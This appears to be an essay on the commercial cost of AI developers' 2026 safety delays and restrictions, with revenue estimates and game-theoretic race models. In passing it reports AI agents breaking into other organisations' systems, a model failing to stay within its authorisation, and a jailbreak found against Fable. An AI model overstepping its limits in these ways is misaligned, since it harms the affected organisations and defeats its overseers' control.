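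Only the developer has the data to estimate c. It could give randomly chosen customers a slightly stricter or looser filter and compare their spending three months later, although it might not want to loosen a filter against serious dangers for an experiment. Comparing sales before and after a change is less reliable. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was trying to scale back some safeguards on Mythos and Fable after customers complained about frequent refusals. But Anthropic was also responding to complaints about price and data retention, so a rise in Fable's sales that autumn wouldn't show which change had caused it.

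Correct refusals also lose revenue. The sum is probably small, and some of it is worth losing, because a customer who uses Claude for a cyberattack can lead to lawsuits and bad press that cost more than the customer paid.

### What restrictions bring in

The best evidence that restrictions can attract customers comes from the Pentagon dispute. On 28 February, the day after the ban, Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's US store, according to the site Lightsource.

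A free download brings in no revenue unless the user later pays. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so Anthropic would have needed about 420,000 extra subscribers for a year to replace the Pentagon contract, and about a million to replace the $250 million from the public sector and the named private deals. If 3% of new users subscribed, that would take about 14 million downloads for the contract and 35 million for the larger sum. A surge in one country's app store might have produced 14 million downloads, but probably not 35 million.

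If the contract had been Anthropic's only loss, refusing it might therefore have cost almost nothing, or even been profitable. But the publicity depended on the government's reaction. Few people would have downloaded Claude because of a clause in a contract they had never heard of, so a developer can't count on the gain without also expecting some retaliation.

Business customers seem to want a different kind of safety. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a survey of 820 organisations in the first half of 2026, in which 53% named privacy and security as a top challenge in adopting AI. A company worried about its own data wants a supplier that stores less of it, so a policy like the one for Fable makes a supplier less attractive. But the survey measures stated concerns, and respondents may not pay more to have them addressed.

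On its help page, Anthropic quoted the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company, praising that policy. Anthropic chose which quotes to publish, and neither quote shows that the speaker's company bought more because of the policy.

A reputation for safety could be worth more in hiring. If each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees cost $1 million a year, as assumed earlier for its engineers, and the reputation let the company pay them 3% less, it would save about $160 million a year, slightly more than the $150 million of revenue lost in the public sector. But nobody has published a measurement of such a discount, and it would come from Anthropic's whole record, so no single restriction should get credit for all of it.

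Anthropic's valuation is a test of its claim that the market will reward safety. SAN argued that a premium valuation at Anthropic's listing would show that the market preferred safety to speed, while Axios thought that the company's legal duty to balance profit against the public interest might lead some investors to discount the shares. The valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, despite the ban, but growth in sales can explain the whole increase because the valuation was about 20 times annualized revenue both times. That multiple could still include a premium for safety, which a comparison of Anthropic's own valuations can't reveal.

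Anthropic's own behaviour is the strongest evidence that the restrictions on Fable did not bring in more business than they drove away. If they had, Anthropic would have had no commercial reason to relax them. It relaxed the storage of prompts and was trying to relax the refusal of borderline requests within three months of the launch. It has kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though they have probably cost it more than they have earned.

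## Withheld releases: revenue and share prices before and after

Ramp's records allow at least a rough estimate of what Anthropic's conditions on Fable cost, because the model was on sale. A model that nobody can buy has no sales figures, so analysts have to infer the cost from the rest of the developer's business. OpenAI and Anthropic withheld, withdrew or restricted several models in 2026, and revenue figures exist for the months around each episode, but share prices are mostly missing.

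### Comparing growth with growth

Revenue in this industry rises so fast that almost any event is followed by an increase. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a second business, similar to the first, that the event did not touch:

Effect = growth of the developer's revenue − growth of the comparison's revenue

Economists call this difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two businesses would have grown at the same rate without the event, and that the event did not affect the comparison business.

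The second assumption fails when the developers compete. Suppose two developers each earn a steady $100 million a day. One withdraws a model, and customers who spend $5 million a day move to the other. The first developer's revenue falls by 5% and the second's rises by 5%, so the formula gives a loss of 10%, or $10 million a day, which is twice the true loss.

### Event studies

An event study uses share prices instead. It estimates an event's value from the unexpected move in a company's shares around the time the news came out. The analyst first measures how the shares normally move with the market, usually over several months of earlier trading, and then subtracts the move that the market explains:

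Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Change in value = abnormal return × market value before the event

Here β is the percentage the shares usually move when the market moves by 1%, and α is their average return on days when the market is flat. If the news took several days to spread, the analyst adds up the abnormal returns for those days.

The method assumes that investors first learned the news during the chosen days, that no other important news about the company came out then, and that investors judged the consequences correctly. Its advantage is that it could capture lost position (L) as well as forgone revenue (F), because a share price reflects expected profits for years ahead.

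An event study can detect only large effects. If a company's shares typically move by 2% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, an abnormal return has to reach about 4% before chance is an unlikely explanation. For a company worth $1.3 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, 4% is about $50 billion. The earlier estimate for a 30-day delay at Anthropic was $450 million to $850 million, which is at least 60 times too small to detect.

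### Who made each decision

| Model | What happened in 2026 | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic used it internally from 24 February and gave outside access only to selected partners | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | Released 9 June, withdrawn 12 June, back on 1 July | The US government |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited to a few trusted partners from 26 June, with a general launch in July | OpenAI, at the government's request |
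| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI slowed development on 7 August and began the release on 3 September, with the strongest cyber functions restricted | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the release planned for October and sold GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI |

The last column affects how much an estimate can show, because a developer is more likely to hold back a model when waiting would lose it little revenue, for example when it is short of chips or its current model is still selling well. Estimates based on delays that developers choose will therefore tend to understate the cost of an average delay. A government order avoids this problem if its timing is unrelated to the developer's sales.

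### The Fable suspension

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department used national-security export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale. The government lifted the restrictions about 18 days later, on 30 June.

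The suspension is the best natural experiment among the five episodes because Anthropic didn't choose the date, and there is no sign that its sales influenced the government's choice. The timing was not entirely random, though. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the order to a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that Amazon had reportedly discovered.

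Quarterly revenue is a poor guide to the suspension's effect. The government took Anthropic's best model off the market for part of the second quarter, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% that quarter. Asianet Newsable gives growth of 132% for the quarter before and 47% for the quarter after. Treating these figures as cause and effect would lead to the absurd conclusion that the suspension sped up growth.

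The suspension blocked roughly $300 million of Fable sales, too little to see in Anthropic's total revenue. Anthropic's annual run rate was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, which suggests revenue of about $150 million a day in June. Fable's share of business spending on Anthropic later levelled off at about 11%, and the estimate assumes it would have had that share from the start. Some of those customers would have bought another Claude model instead, so the net loss was smaller.

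| Share of the blocked sales that went to other Claude models | Revenue lost | Gross profit lost, at margins of 45% to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300m | $140m–$260m |
| Half | $150m | $70m–$130m |
| Four-fifths | $60m | $30m–$50m |

Even the first row would have raised the quarter's growth only from 144% to 151%.

The direct loss was probably smaller than the figure in the first row, because many users wouldn't have paid extra for Fable in June. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had included it in paid subscriptions at no extra cost until 22 June, more than halfway through the suspension. Until then, the only subscription revenue Anthropic lost was from new subscriptions and upgrades that Fable would have attracted. Companies using the model through the developer platform paid from the start, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Interest in a new model is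 also often highest at launch, so the suspension may have covered the weeks when demand for Fable would have been strongest.

Unpublished monthly figures seem to have shown some effect. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the government's limits on Fable, and then rebounded. The article doesn't give the size of the slowdown. A quick rebound would fit a loss that was mainly F, with few customers leaving for good.

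### Usage during the 18 days

OpenRouter's total traffic grew from about 24 trillion tokens in the week of 2–8 June to 29 trillion in the week of Fable's release, then to 32 trillion in each of the next two weeks, when Fable was unavailable. Anthropic's share shrank during the month. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, came out in the middle of the suspension and took much of the share Anthropic lost, so the drop doesn't show how many people left because Fable was suspended. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway stayed above 60% throughout.

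The period before the suspension is too short to be a useful baseline. Fable had been on sale for three days, in the middle of a launch surge.

The period afterwards is no easier to interpret, because a rise or fall in Fable's use in July could have come from any of several events. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reported that subscribers would have to buy credits to use the model from 8 July. Anthropic postponed the change, and by 12 July it had extended access to 19 July. Willison (2026) saw the extension as a response to the arrival of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of the same class. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July.

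OpenAI is a poor comparison too, because it may have gained customers from the suspension. From 26 June it was also limiting access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so for the last days of the suspension both companies had a model that most customers couldn't buy.

Daily usage data for each model could give a much better estimate. An analyst could check what developers who used Fable between 9 and 12 June used on Saturday 13 June, before prices or rival products had changed. Anthropic lost little if most of their requests went to Opus 4.8, but it lost L as well if they went to OpenAI and stayed there after 1 July. Fable's early users were probably keener than most to try new models, so the result would overstate how readily ordinary customers switch.

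A suspension is also an imperfect stand-in for a voluntary delay. Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers had begun to use, which is more disruptive than launching late. But customers knew the government was responsible and may have been more patient than they would be with a company that chose to withhold its model.

### Mythos and Astra

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* calls the decision voluntary and dates the model's first internal use to 24 February. Fable 5, a version of the Mythos 5 model with safeguards, went on sale 105 days later. An Anthropic executive told Axios at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release.

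Anthropic's run rate more than doubled between March and May, while it was withholding Mythos. That growth came from the models the company was selling, so it can't be used to estimate how much Mythos would have added.

Fable's later sales give a rough guide to what a public Mythos would have earned. Anthropic's published run rates imply revenue of about $10 billion during the 105 days. If Mythos sales had equaled 11% of that, they would have been $1.1 billion. If four-fifths of those sales had replaced other Claude sales, Anthropic would have given up about $220 million of revenue. Both figures are probably too high, because no developer releases a model on the day it starts using it internally, and the selected partners may have paid for access.

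OpenAI also chose on its own to delay the release of Astra. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the government of its plan. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the "critical" threshold behind the decision applies to a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

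OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days later. The delay may have been shorter, since OpenAI had not announced a release date. At August's run rate, the loss was about $160 million if all 27 days were delay, a fifth of the company's gross profit depended on the new model, and the premium halves every three months.

Restricting Astra's cyber functions has a separate cost. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has full access. OpenAI loses sales to security firms that would have paid for those functions, but almost nothing from customers who use Astra for other work. The total loss depends on how much security firms would have spent, which can't be estimated from OpenAI's overall revenue.

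### The model that OpenAI shelved

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI made this decision itself, although it was under heavy pressure at the time because its agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

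A developer that delays a release still collects whatever is left of the release premium at launch, while one that cancels it loses the premium until a successor takes over. The formula for a delay in which rivals cause the premium to decay also applies to a cancellation if d is the number of days until the successor arrives.

If a successor would have replaced GPT-6.1 Astra after 60 days, and the model's premium halves every three months, the lost premium equals 48 days at its initial level. The loss is about $550 million if OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion and a fifth of its gross profit depended on the model. If sales of GPT-6.1 Sol replaced four-fifths of the premium, the loss falls to about $110 million. The 60 days and the four-fifths are guesses, but having another new model to sell clearly reduces the cost of withholding the best one.

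As with OpenAI's training pauses, only part of this is the cost of a safety commitment, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

### OpenAI's revenue across its August pause

OpenAI's revenue run rate had passed $40 billion in August, when the company announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. On 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. If both figures are right and measure the same thing, revenue grew by about three-quarters in roughly seven weeks.

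The growth does not show that the pause cost nothing, because the pause affected training for future models while OpenAI went on selling the ones it had already finished. If the pause delayed a later model by two weeks, OpenAI would lose sales in the weeks when that model should have been available, possibly months later. The growth also has other likely causes, including GPT-5.6, the July price cut and the release of Astra on 3 September.

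The loss from delaying a release would be hard to detect even after it began. At a run rate of $70 billion and a 30% gross margin, a model that accounts for a fifth of gross profit earns OpenAI about $11.5 million of gross profit a day. A two-week delay would cost about $150 million. The reported increase in revenue since August adds about $25 million of gross profit a day, so that growth could mask a temporary loss less than half its size.

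A useful comparison would need an estimate of when OpenAI would have released its next model without the pause. Its past release dates might help, but the company was also moving work to more secure systems, and it halted training again in September.

### What share prices have shown

People often cite two earlier cases involving Alphabet, Google's parent company. On 8 February 2023, after Google's chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement, Alphabet's shares fell by about 7.7%, a loss of roughly $100 billion in market value. The US market fell by about 1.1% that day. Assuming a β of 1 and an α of zero, the abnormal return was −6.6%, worth around $90 billion. But Microsoft had presented its AI search engine the day before, and Google held an AI event on the day of the fall, so investors had more to react to than the wrong answer.

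In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people, after users complained about historically inaccurate pictures. Its shares rose by about 1% on the Thursday it announced the pause, then fell by about 4.4% the following Monday, losing roughly $80 billion in market value. An event study would find damage only if it included the Monday, and some of that day's fall may have come from continuing criticism of Google rather than from the pause.

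Neither case shows the cost of withholding a finished model for safety. The share price fell after a mistake in Bard, which Google was hurrying to present. To the extent that more careful testing would have prevented the fall, the $90 billion loss is evidence of B, the commercial benefit of keeping a commitment. Google paused the Gemini feature after its faults had already embarrassed the company.

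Share prices can't show how investors reacted to the pauses of 2026. OpenAI has no listed shares, and Anthropic stated in its S-1 that its main class of stock had no public market before the offering. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, months after the Fable suspension.

Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, but their share prices are too imprecise a measure of the suspension's effect. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts each stake at more than $100 billion at the offering price. If the suspension had reduced the value of such a stake by 5%, the owner would have lost $5 billion, or 0.25% of the value of a $2 trillion company. Ordinary daily share price movements are several times larger. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter notes that Alphabet's shares also fell around the time of the suspension,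 after prominent researchers announced they were leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic.

The nearest thing to a market reaction concerns Anthropic's third quarter. thezvi reports that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as the company's value, marked Anthropic down by about 4% on news of its revenue. Some investors cut their valuations by 25%, from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, on largely the same news. Neither reaction isolates the effect of weaker models, so neither figure is the cost of a safety measure.

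Anthropic's first day of trading doesn't help estimate the commercial cost of its safety pledge. In a message that day, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offering price of $83, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A supporter of the pledge could cite that gain, and a critic could cite the 13% fall from the opening price of $111.50, but both moves have simpler explanations in how the banks priced the offering and in early trading. Anthropic also had no earlier share prices for calculating a normal return.

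From now on, Anthropic's share price will react when the company announces that it is delaying a model. Reactions in the first few months will be hard to interpret because most existing shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, and the end of that period, around mid-May 2027, may itself move the price. Analysts could also check how Anthropic's shares move when OpenAI delays a model, since a rise would suggest that investors expect customers to switch to Anthropic.

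Unlike revenue from June, share prices could also reflect the cost of expected future restrictions. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard. In a passage Willison quoted in June, Ball argued that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies that the government allows. If investors expected such limits to become permanent, they would lower their valuation of a developer by far more than 18 days of lost sales.

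### When the public bears more of the cost

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it. When a company uses a powerful model only internally, outsiders have less chance to understand and prepare for it, and safety researchers elsewhere can't use it in their work. Delay also concentrates advanced AI in a few hands. The author isn't confident about this, and accepts that waiting probably reduces misuse in the short term.

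If the argument is right, the public lost something when Anthropic withheld Mythos, but C doesn't include that loss. The argument matters for the estimate because Anthropic could still use Mythos to speed up its own research, and the chips that would have served the model to customers were free for other work. Withholding it also kept rivals from using it in their research or training their models on its outputs. An estimate based only on lost sales leaves out these benefits and overstates what the decision cost Anthropic.

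Sales figures can understate the cost when a developer also restricts internal use. During OpenAI's September halt, its researchers couldn't work with the company's best models, and that loss doesn't appear in that month's sales figures. A promise to delay public release can therefore cost much less than a promise to stop using the model altogether, even if both keep it off the market for the same number of days.

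## Models of competition: how the cost depends on what rivals do

By the earlier estimates, a 30-day delay in August 2026 would have cost OpenAI about $180 million if its rivals kept advancing, but only about $7 million if the whole industry's releases slipped by 30 days. A developer deciding whether to keep a promise can't be sure which will happen, so its expected cost depends on how it thinks its rivals will respond.

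### A game with two developers

Suppose that a developer and its rival each have a new model ready and can either release it on schedule or spend 30 more days on safety work. The table shows how each outcome would change their profits compared with both releasing on schedule. Each cell gives the developer's change first and the rival's second. The figures are invented, although $500 million is within the range estimated for the cost of a month's delay at Anthropic.

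| | Rival delays | Rival releases on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | −$50m / −$50m | −$500m / +$300m |
| Developer releases on schedule | +$300m / −$500m | $0 / $0 |

A developer that delays alone loses ten times as much as one whose rival delays too. If there is an even chance that the rival follows, the expected cost is

0.5 × $50m + 0.5 × $500m = $275m

This calculation assumes that the rival delays only because the developer did, and a rival's restraint makes a promise cheap only in that case. If the rival would delay anyway, the developer would gain $300 million by breaking its promise and lose $50 million by keeping it, so the promise would cost $350 million.

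Each of the two developers would lose $50 million if both delayed, so profit alone gives them no reason to do it. Suppose each also cares about the safety gained when both delay, and would pay up to V for it. If V is less than $50 million, neither wants a joint delay. If V is between $50 million and $350 million, both want one, but each would still do better by breaking an agreement to delay, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. If V is above $350 million, each will keep the agreement as long as it trusts the other to do so.

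In *The role of cooperation in responsible AI development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five things that make cooperation between AI developers more likely, each of which corresponds to part of this game. Trust raises the probability that the rival follows. Low exposure means a smaller loss from delaying alone, and low advantage means a smaller gain from releasing while the other waits. A larger shared benefit from caution raises V. A larger shared loss when nobody is cautious makes both payoffs in the bottom-right cell negative. Their argument implies that developers can reduce the commercial cost of a safety promise without changing what it requires, for example by letting outsiders check that they are keeping it.

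### Probability, lead and number of rivals

The $500 million has two parts. One is the $50 million of sales that the developer would lose even if its rival waited. The other is the $450 million, or $15 million a day, that it loses because customers can buy the rival's new model for 30 days before its own. If the developer has a lead, meaning that the rival's model won't be ready until some days later, it loses the second part only for the days it actually spends behind:

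C = J + (1 − p) × k × max(0, d − ℓ)

Here J is the cost of a joint delay, p is the probability that the rival follows, k is the loss for each day behind, d is the length of the delay and ℓ is the lead. Costs are in dollars and times are in days. The lead is zero for a developer that is already behind, because it would have spent the earlier days behind even without the delay.

| Lead | Rival never follows | Even odds | 90% chance that it follows |
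|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500m | $275m | $95m |
| 10 days | $350m | $200m | $80m |
| 20 days | $200m | $125m | $65m |
| 30 days or more | $50m | $50m | $50m |

With no lead, each ten-point rise in the probability saves $45 million. With a 30-day lead, the rival's response makes no difference. (The formula is a little too kind to leaders, because a model with no equal on the market probably earns more per day, which raises J.)

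The effect of extra rivals depends on how customers behave. If customers all move to whichever new model is available, one rival that refuses to wait is enough to cause the full loss. If each of n rivals follows independently with probability p, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − pⁿ. With p at 50% and no lead, the expected cost rises from $275 million with one rival to $390 million with two and $490 million with five. With five rivals, p would have to be 87% for the expected cost to fall back to $275 million.

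If the damage is instead proportional to the share of rivals that refuse, the expected cost stays at $275 million however many rivals there are. Programmers move quickly to new models, so they are probably closer to the first pattern, while companies with long-standing integrations are probably closer to the second. Rivals' decisions also aren't independent, because they watch each other and one refusal may persuade the others to refuse.

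### What the race models assume

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In its model, several teams race to build a transformative AI, and only one can win. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The probability of avoiding a disaster equals the winner's s. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

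If the teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the best two teams, s the leader's safety level and e the enmity between teams. The runner-up can win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, and its expected score is then the same as its safety level. If it lets the leader win, its expected score is s(1 − e). It will therefore overtake whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below that level. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level can be at most 0.4, which leaves at least a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader could be completely safe.

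More teams make this race more dangerous because the best two tend to be closer in capability. If capabilities are random and evenly spread, the average gap between the top two is half as large with five teams as with two. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, since a runner-up that knows it is close has a reason to take more risk. This finding counts against promises to publish capability tests, but not against publishing evidence that a developer is keeping its promises, which ought to raise trust.

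Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2020), by Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, developers copy strategies that have been succeeding. Each can work safely, or work faster and risk a setback, and the first to finish wins a large prize. When the race is short, developers who ignore safety win. But private and public interests conflict only for some combinations of risk and timing, so a rule that penalises all risk-taking can do harm. In later work, Han and co-authors found that voluntary commitments can solve the problem if someone punishes signatories who break them. The punishment raises B (commercial benefit), as with any promise that binds a developer.

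Robert Trager and co-authors treat safety and performance as competing uses of the same effort. When safety takes less effort, a developer in a race may use some of the effort saved to go faster. Anthropic's more efficient classifiers, for example, may have freed computing power for more capable models as well as making it easier to keep a safety commitment.

### A game about release dates

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models the decision that most resembles a delayed launch. The paper is an unreviewed preprint that Qi calls preliminary and incomplete. Two identical developers each choose when to release an AI system. The system improves with time, but more and more slowly, and money earned later is worth less. The first to release takes a share α of the market, where α is more than half.

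Let g(t) be what the whole market would pay for a model released at time t, discounted to the present. A developer with no rival would release at the time T when g is highest. With a rival, each has to compare releasing early for the larger share with waiting until T for the smaller one. The two are equally good at the time t* that satisfies

α × g(t*) = (1 − α) × g(T)

Waiting pays better until t*. After that, each developer wants to release just before the other, so the first release happens at t*. In Qi's numerical example, a developer with no rival would release at 2.40 units of time, but with a rival and a first-mover share of 70%, the first release comes at 0.38. The same equation gives the other rows below.

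| Share that goes to the first to release | Time of first release |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 |
| 55% | 1.05 |
| 60% | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.08 |

Even a small first-mover advantage leads firms to release much earlier, because they gain little by waiting for the last improvements. Qi also finds that more firms lead to earlier release, but that result assumes that the leader's share stays at α while more followers divide the rest. The release time depends only on the ratio between the leader's share and one follower's share. If the leader always earns, say, twice as much as each follower, adding firms doesn't change the release time.

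Two of the paper's proofs contain errors that affect its conclusions. One error undermines its best-known claim, that a mandatory waiting period backfires because developers declare their models finished earlier and the public gets worse ones. In the proof, the waiting period multiplies the payoffs from leading and following by the same factor, which cancels out. Developers therefore still declare their models finished at t*, and they release the same models later. For a waiting period half as long as t*, Qi's example puts social welfare at −1.14, compared with −0.59 without a waiting period. The corrected figure is about −0.58, slightly better than with no waiting period.

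The other error is that Qi has both developers release at t* and split the market equally. Each would earn more by letting the other go first and waiting until T, so in equilibrium one releases early and the other late. Qi's prediction that rivals' launches will cluster therefore doesn't follow from the model, though the paper cites four launches in six days of November 2025 as support.

In the corrected model, the developer that rushes gets 70% of the market with a poor product, and the one that waits gets 30% with a good one. These outcomes are worth the same by the definition of t*, so a developer that promises in advance to wait until T loses nothing, even if its rival makes no such promise. If both wait, each earns two-thirds more than it would in the race.

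This applies only while evenly matched developers are still deciding how long to work on a model. Once a model is finished, a developer that waits a month for an outside evaluator loses market share without improving the product much, and the cost is again similar to the $500 million in the payoff table.

### Whether there is one prize

The most pessimistic results depend on most of the prize going to one winner. In *Racing to the precipice*, a losing team's payoff falls as its enmity toward the winner rises, and in Han and colleagues' short races, the prize outweighs anything earned along the way. In Qi's model, the damage shrinks as α approaches one half, where it disappears.

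The market for AI models doesn't look like that so far, since leads last weeks and customers often stay with a slightly weaker model. An established developer that delays a release by one month probably loses a few percent of its business, so α for a single release is close to one half.

Developers may be racing for something larger, though. According to thezvi, Anthropic's S-1 describes a core business plan of "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and claims that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. If the first developer to do this could stay ahead permanently, the winner-takes-all models would fit, and the cost of a delay would be

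Cost = reduction in the chance of winning × value of winning

If a six-week delay cut a developer's chance of winning a $1.5 trillion prize by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $15 billion, more than ten times the estimate based on lost sales of one model. Nobody has good evidence for the size of the prize or for how much a delay would reduce the chance of winning it. People who disagree about the cost of a long pause may simply disagree about whether such a prize exists.

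### How rivals responded in 2026

OpenAI's pause in August tested p, and the two rivals whose reactions the press recorded didn't follow at the time. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI with Meta in the title *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

Anthropic disclosed its own summer pause less than two weeks later. It was responding to break-ins by its own models, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, presented the pause as following OpenAI. Given its length, the pause had probably begun before the company said it saw no need to slow down. Neither company's pause depended on the other's, but the overlap still reduced the cost to both, because each fell behind the other more slowly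 than it would have if it had paused alone.

On 30 November, Amodei then announced that Anthropic had, on its own, put off pretraining its next model. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) The company had planned to begin in November and would now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, that smaller research projects continued, and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

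Under the assumptions used for a delayed launch, Anthropic would lose $600 million to $1.1 billion if the model reached customers six weeks late and rivals didn't wait, but only about $25 million to $45 million if all its rivals waited too. Google, at least, kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that seems to be a repost, counts four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Amodei describing the six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

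Outsiders can't confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in its S-1. The share price can't be used to measure the cost either. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay, but investors had known about most of the delay for a month from the S-1, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them.

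Amodei also wrote, in an October post that Tech Trenches quotes, that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos earlier in the year. The size of the lead matters in the formula as much as the length of the delay. A company several months ahead can hold a model back for weeks and still be first, but it then has a smaller lead for the next delay.

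### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their promises conditional on what competitors do. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to show that it is.

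This last requirement prevents a downward spiral. Suppose two developers have the same clause, and one lowers its safeguards to just above those of a careless third company. The other can then do the same, but neither can go below the third company's safeguards unless that company lowers its own.

Under the framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't attach the same three conditions to this judgement, so a rival's release could make approval easier without a public announcement. These provisions are in the April 2025 version and may change, since Constantin describes OpenAI as rethinking its approach to safety in August 2026.

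Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, it had promised to pause training or delay deployment if safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

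There is a good case for conditions like these. If a rival is already selling an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a careful developer that holds back its own model may lose $500 million and prevent very little harm. It may also lose influence, staff and revenue it would have used to make later models safer. And a company that would give way under such pressure is more honest if it admits this beforehand.

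But the conditions remove the obligation in the cases where it would cost the most. In the payoff table, a promise that lapses when the rival releases on schedule binds the developer only when keeping it costs $50 million. Even if the developer waits ten days to confirm that its rival has released and then releases too, its loss from delaying alone falls from $500 million to about $170 million, and the expected cost of the promise at even odds falls from $275 million to about $110 million. An observer who sees the developer keep such a promise learns much less about what it would sacrifice for safety.

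The lead condition is the harder of the two to defend as a commitment, because it may almost never apply. If "significant" means more than a few months, American developers rarely have such a lead, by Amodei's own account. Anthropic also has to judge its own lead, which involves guessing what its rivals haven't released yet. OpenAI's clause at least begins with something outsiders can see, a rival's product on the market.

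Both clauses suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic believe a rival may well refuse to wait, and that waiting alone could then cost more than they would be willing to pay. A company has no reason to write an exemption for a situation it considers cheap or impossible. The clauses don't give either amount, but the November delay suggests that Anthropic would be willing to pay more than its policy implies. It accepted a delay of at least six weeks without any sign that its rivals would do the same, although it may have thought it had enough of a lead.

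### Acting together

If restraint is expensive mainly because rivals don't join in, the obvious remedy is an agreement among them. After the summer's break-ins, more than 1,000 technology workers petitioned the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). In September, Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that the only step Anthropic promised to take regardless of what others did was to let independent evaluators work inside the company. The steps that would slow development depended on agreement between companies, and then between governments.

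Evaluators cost little compared with a delay, and they could also make a delay less costly, because a rival is more likely to wait if it can check that everyone else is waiting. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September may help in the same way, since it covers internal controls and outside auditors. But it is voluntary, and those terms do not commit the signatories to a common pace.

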